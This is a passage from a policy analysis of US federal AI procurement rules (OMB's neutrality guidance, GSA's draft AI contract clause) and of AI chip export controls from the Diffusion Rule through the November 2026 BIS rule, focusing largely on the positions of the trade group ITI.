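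OMB held listening sessions with industry in September 2025. Washington Technology's *White House seeks industry input as it crafts "anti-woke" AI guidelines* (2025) reports that officials wanted to hear about transparency, auditable risk management and the handling of politically sensitive topics. OMB issued the resulting guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* advises vendors to review new contract clauses to reduce the risk of termination.

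The memo was milder than the order's title. Axios found that it resembled the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts and used the word "woke" only when citing the order. Vendors have to supply enough information for an agency to judge whether a model follows the two principles. CDO Magazine lists training summaries, evaluation scores, developer resources and ways for users to give feedback as acceptable material. Agencies should not demand model weights, the numerical values that determine a model's output and are usually a developer's most valuable secret. OMB largely turned a dispute about political content into a documentation requirement, though an official still has to decide whether the model complies.

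### Selling a language model to an agency

Suppose a small company in Ohio wants to sell its language model to the Department of Veterans Affairs for summarizing benefit files. Under the plan, it could seek a place in GSA's toolbox, where department staff could compare its model with others. The catalog might show that another agency already uses the model for similar work, which would help a company new to federal contracting. The department would also be under pressure to give its employees access to such tools. The company would still have to meet privacy and data rules.

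The company must now show that the model follows the Unbiased AI Principles. It might provide a summary of how it trained the model, the model's scores on tests of factual accuracy and political slant, and a way for staff to report bad answers. A firm that only resells another developer's model would have less to provide. Government Executive (2025) reports that OMB's guidance allows for this by linking the information available from a vendor to its role in the supply chain.

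Suppose the company has written hidden instructions telling the model to recommend diversity programs whenever someone asks for management advice. An agency would probably regard this as an ideological judgment. The company could delete the instructions or show them to users, since the neutrality principle allows judgments that users can readily see. An unintended slant that the model picked up from its training text is a harder case. The neutrality principle covers only judgments encoded intentionally, but an official could still point to particular answers and say the model was not truth-seeking.

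The order also requires terms that let the department terminate the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model if the department finds a breach that the vendor does not correct within a reasonable time. On a $400,000 contract, a $150,000 decommissioning bill might cost the Ohio company its whole profit. Microsoft would hardly notice such a bill, but the risk may discourage the new suppliers that ITI and ADI hoped faster purchasing would attract.

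### When a contract makes a standard binding

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and a company can ignore it when selling to private customers who do not ask for it. But if a federal contract requires documentation consistent with the framework, a supplier that signs the contract and fails to produce the documentation is in breach. The supplier therefore has to follow the framework or give up the sale, even though NIST has not made it mandatory.

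GSA proposed a requirement of this kind in March 2026. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that the draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for documentation consistent with NIST's framework. GSA intended to add the clause to all its Multiple Award Schedule contracts, the standing agreements agencies use to order commercial products, so it would have applied to existing suppliers as well as new ones.

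In 2019, ITI had warned NIST that naming a specific standard in a procurement could prevent an agency from choosing the best fit, limit competition to companies that support that standard, and raise costs. It added that procurement officers often cited standards with little understanding of their purpose. ITI proposed that agencies instead ask for alignment with a range of standards, preferably international ones. NIST's framework is broader than the single technical solutions ITI had in mind, so the warning applies to it less strongly. The framework's revision also complicates purchasing, because a contract would have to specify whether a supplier must follow the 2023 text or whatever NIST publishes next.

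Other trade groups were more comfortable with the NIST framework than with the rest of GSA's draft. The draft also required neutral and nonpartisan systems, subjected them to automated federal tests for bias and truthfulness, and could charge vendors that failed for decommissioning. In MeriTalk's *GSA's Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*, ADI complained that the draft did not define terms such as "ideological dogmas". It argued that strict truthfulness does not suit systems that generate answers by probability, and proposed requiring reasonable efforts instead. ADI asked GSA to align the clause with NIST's framework, presumably because its members already knew how to comply with it. It also said the clause would force companies to maintain a separate product for the government. SIIA warned that agencies could lose access to the most advanced AI.

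GSA published a revised clause on 17 June 2026, with comments due by 3 August, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The new version is narrower, applying only where a language model processes government data under a GSA contract. However, PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm, found its obligations more detailed and enforceable for the contractors it covers. The bias principles remain, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that a violation could lead to termination for cause, which can hurt a contractor's chances of winning later contracts.

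Responses to this version were mixed. The Professional Services Council's *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026) welcomed a narrower license for the government and better protection of contractors' intellectual property. BSA, which represents software companies, still called the bias requirements infeasible and wanted the clause limited to developers, since a firm that provides a service using someone else's model would probably be unable to comply. ACT (2026), another technology trade group, asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks when it signs a contract and not change them afterwards. That would help the Ohio company considerably, because it could run the tests before accepting the risk. EPIC (2026) and three other civil society groups acknowledged that GSA had improved the draft's privacy safeguards, but urged it to remove the bias requirements, which they called ill-defined.

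Flynn testified six days before GSA published the revision and did not mention federal purchasing or the bias rule, so ITI's current position on both is unclear.

GSA said the June notice was meant to gather views before it decided on further action, possibly a formal rulemaking. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued a final clause. OMB's guidance already applies, and Trump's order gave each agency until 11 March 2026, 90 days after the guidance was published, to adopt its own procedures. Until GSA settles on common wording, a supplier may have to prove the same model's neutrality in different ways to different agencies.

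## Export controls and the promotion of American AI abroad

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Foreign buyers matter far more than federal agencies to the chip makers among ITI's members. Flynn told the Senate that about three-quarters of the American semiconductor industry's sales in 2023 were outside the United States. When ITI wrote to the White House in March 2025, a Biden administration rule was about to limit how many advanced AI chips companies could sell in most of the world.

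The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule five days before Biden left office. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, so the limits would start to apply on 15 May. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

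| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A fixed national cap through 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | BIS would normally refuse a license |

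BIS set the caps in total computing power. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converts each country's allowance into 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the usual chip for comparing AI hardware. Those chips would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. The same allowance would cover fewer of Nvidia's newer, faster chips, about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 of the GB300s that followed.

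There were several ways to get more:

- A buyer could take up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a license, and these did not count toward the cap.
- A government could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained.
- A company based in a capped country could apply for its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, if it met security and human rights conditions.
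- An American cloud company could get a general authorization to build abroad, but it had to keep half of its AI computing power at home and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country.

### ITI's objections

MeriTalk's account of the filing doesn't mention export controls, but Oxman had set out ITI's position on them in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 7 January 2025, before BIS published the rule. According to Freifeld's Reuters report, *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*, ITI said the rule would place arbitrary limits on sales abroad and hand the global market to competitors. ITI asked the department to issue any such controls as a proposed rule, which would let companies comment before it took effect. Six days later, ITI and other associations complained in a letter to Biden, published as NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), that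 agencies were bypassing the normal process in the administration's last days.

ITI and four other trade groups had given fuller reasons in December, in SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). They expected capped countries to turn to Chinese suppliers and doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system. They also warned that exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors, to know how much of a cap remained. BIS partly addressed the last problem in the published rule by counting licensed chips itself and promising to post each country's running total online. The staffing complaint was harder to answer, and ITI has repeated it ever since.

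### The rescission and a sale to Malaysia

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued, much as ITI had, that the requirements would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. The announcement settled ITI's main known complaint about export policy ten weeks before the Action Plan came out.

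BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and tactics for diverting chips to forbidden buyers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that exporters have to do more checking in return for access to countries where the rule would have limited exports.

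Suppose a Malaysian company wants 10,000 B200 chips for a data center. By CSIS's conversion, that is about 22,700 H100-equivalents, far above the license-free limit. Under the Diffusion Rule, the seller would have needed a license, and the order would have used 46 percent of Malaysia's allowance through 2027. The allowance would have covered two such orders, but not a third unless Malaysia had made an agreement with Washington or the buyer had qualified for its own allowance. An American cloud company could have built the data center instead, but under the 7 percent limit it would have needed about 325,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to place this many in Malaysia.

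After May 2025, a seller could ship 10,000 chips without using up any national allowance. The seller still had to find out whether the chips might end up in China or whether a Chinese company would train models on them. If the buyer's parent company was Chinese, older controls still required a license.

### Promotion and enforcement in the Action Plan

The White House's Action Plan combined a campaign to sell more American AI abroad with proposals for tighter export controls. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose full-stack export packages of American chips, models, software and applications. Agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help the selected groups close deals. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the aim as making American technology the global standard.

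ITI supported the promotion of full-stack AI exports without reservation. Oxman's July 2025 statement praised full-stack exports, energy and AI adoption, but did not mention state laws or tighter export controls. The statement was congratulatory, so these omissions don't show that ITI had no objections. ITI set out its views on export controls in a letter to congressional leaders that September.

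The White House recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, so that officials could tell if any had reached a country of concern. Mondaq's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, interprets this as identifying features "to impose on advanced chips". ITI (2025) called it a "study" and urged Congress to support it instead of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to track exported chips. ITI feared that Chinese chip makers would advertise their products as tracking-free. The word "explore" in the plan supports ITI's milder reading, but the stated purpose would be hard to achieve if companies could opt out.

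ITI agreed more clearly with the plan on monitoring. The White House wanted Commerce to work with intelligence agencies to find where chips were being diverted, and then increase checks on how buyers there used them. In the same letter, ITI backed closer cooperation between BIS and the intelligence agencies and a $122 million budget increase for BIS.

The plan also proposed new controls on chip-making equipment. The United States and its allies already restricted the main machines, but BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* notes the plan's complaint that many component subsystems remained uncontrolled. American manufacturers would lose sales under the new controls if foreign rivals could keep supplying the same parts. The White House therefore wanted allies to adopt American rules and not "backfill", meaning sell what American companies no longer could.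 If allies backfilled anyway, it proposed using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology.

ITI shares the aim of getting allies to match American controls. Flynn told senators that companies in allied countries were selling chip-making equipment to Chinese firms under US restrictions, and that China was using it to produce AI chips. ITI wanted joint controls to stop this. But Flynn also called for negotiation with allies and said that "potentially ever-changing tariffs" made markets less stable, so ITI would probably dislike the plan's threats. ITI seems willing to accept tight controls when its members' competitors have to follow them too, but much less willing when the controls bind only American companies.

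### Market share and diversion

Supporters of wide sales expect a country that builds data centers around American chips to train its engineers to use them, which makes it more likely to buy American cloud services and models later. If the United States refuses the sale, they argue, a competitor could win that business instead. Flynn added that revenue from abroad pays for research and factories in the United States. CSIS also saw a risk that countries whose chip imports were capped would cooperate on a modest AI industry of their own, using open models. The Diffusion Rule encouraged this because it restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights but exempted weights that a developer had made public.

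The fear of losing customers to China depends on China having enough chips to sell. CSIS judged that Huawei was one to two generations behind and could not replace Nvidia in the short term. ITI's September letter cited a press report that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips, but China would still have few to export if its own companies wanted them all. For chips, at least, the argument is more plausible for the late 2020s than for 2025.

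Supporters of tight controls argue that selling chips widely gives China computing power it could not buy directly. The House China Select Committee (2025) told Raimondo that Chinese organizations used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services outside China to access American chips, and said the problem needed a global answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the administration to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule, partly to stop smuggling. Flynn's testimony cites an Anthropic program as an example of ITI members' work, so the company apparently belonged to ITI by June 2026. ITI says its letters express its members' collective opinion, not the position of any one company, and on this subject its position differed greatly from Anthropic's.

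Smuggling is only part of the problem, because Chinese companies can also lease data center capacity abroad. CSIS, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected Malaysia's capacity to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leasing 628 megawatts, or about 18 percent. ByteDance would not have to move any chips to China, so a location check would find nothing wrong. Controls on remote use would address this directly, but ITI's letter warned that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to create such controls, could make American cloud companies less competitive and needed a narrower scope.

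### The American AI Exports Program

One of the orders Trump signed alongside the plan created the American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, was to run it. The program opened on 21 October 2025 with a request for public comment, as Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Seeks Public Input on the American AI Exports Program* reported. Under the order, selected groups of companies can receive federal loans, loan guarantees and technical help but must still comply with export controls.

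By July 2026 the Commerce Department had 78 applications, three times its estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials said they lacked the staff to handle the growing work of commercial diplomacy. In November Commerce announced the first 33 packages and said applications tied to specific foreign opportunities would open on the 30th, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. The first selections came nearly 16 months after Trump's order. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, Akin Gump noted.

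Critics of the program say it subsidizes companies that don't need the help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Suppose a group of companies borrows $1 billion for a data center in Kenya, and federal backing cuts the interest rate from 7 to 5 percent, saving the group $20 million in the first year. If the group would have built the data center at 7 percent, taxpayers have taken on the risk of default and gained nothing. But if the cheaper loan won the contract from a Chinese bidder, the government has gained some of the influence it wanted.

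The number of applications doesn't show whether companies need the program, since they will apply for cheap credit either way. A better test would be how many of the 33 packages had a serious foreign competitor or had failed to find private finance. Flynn defended the program by arguing that promoting American AI inherently reduces the adoption of Chinese technology, which assumes that the sales would not have happened without the program. ITI wants Congress to make the program permanent through a bill called the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act.

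### The November 2026 chip rule

The administration has both loosened and tightened chip controls since the plan. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department has denied that it is bringing back the Diffusion Rule, but *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the department was preparing strict rules of its own.

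On 15 November 2026, BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies and others under US restrictions from evading them by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are, including direct and indirect owners. According to Johnson (2026), the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the commerce secretary found a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain licenses.

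BIS issued this as an interim final rule without prior notice and comment, a procedure ITI had objected to in January 2025. ITI also prefers that BIS, rather than Congress, set the details of controls, because BIS has technical staff. But according to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The Malaysian buyer of 10,000 chips therefore needs a license again. Johnson describes no national quota like the one in the Diffusion Rule, so a large order would not automatically reduce the number of chips available for the next. But the seller also has no published allowance to help it judge its chances of approval. If the data center were part of a full-stack package, the International Trade Administration could promote the sale while BIS, in the same department, was still deciding whether to allow it.
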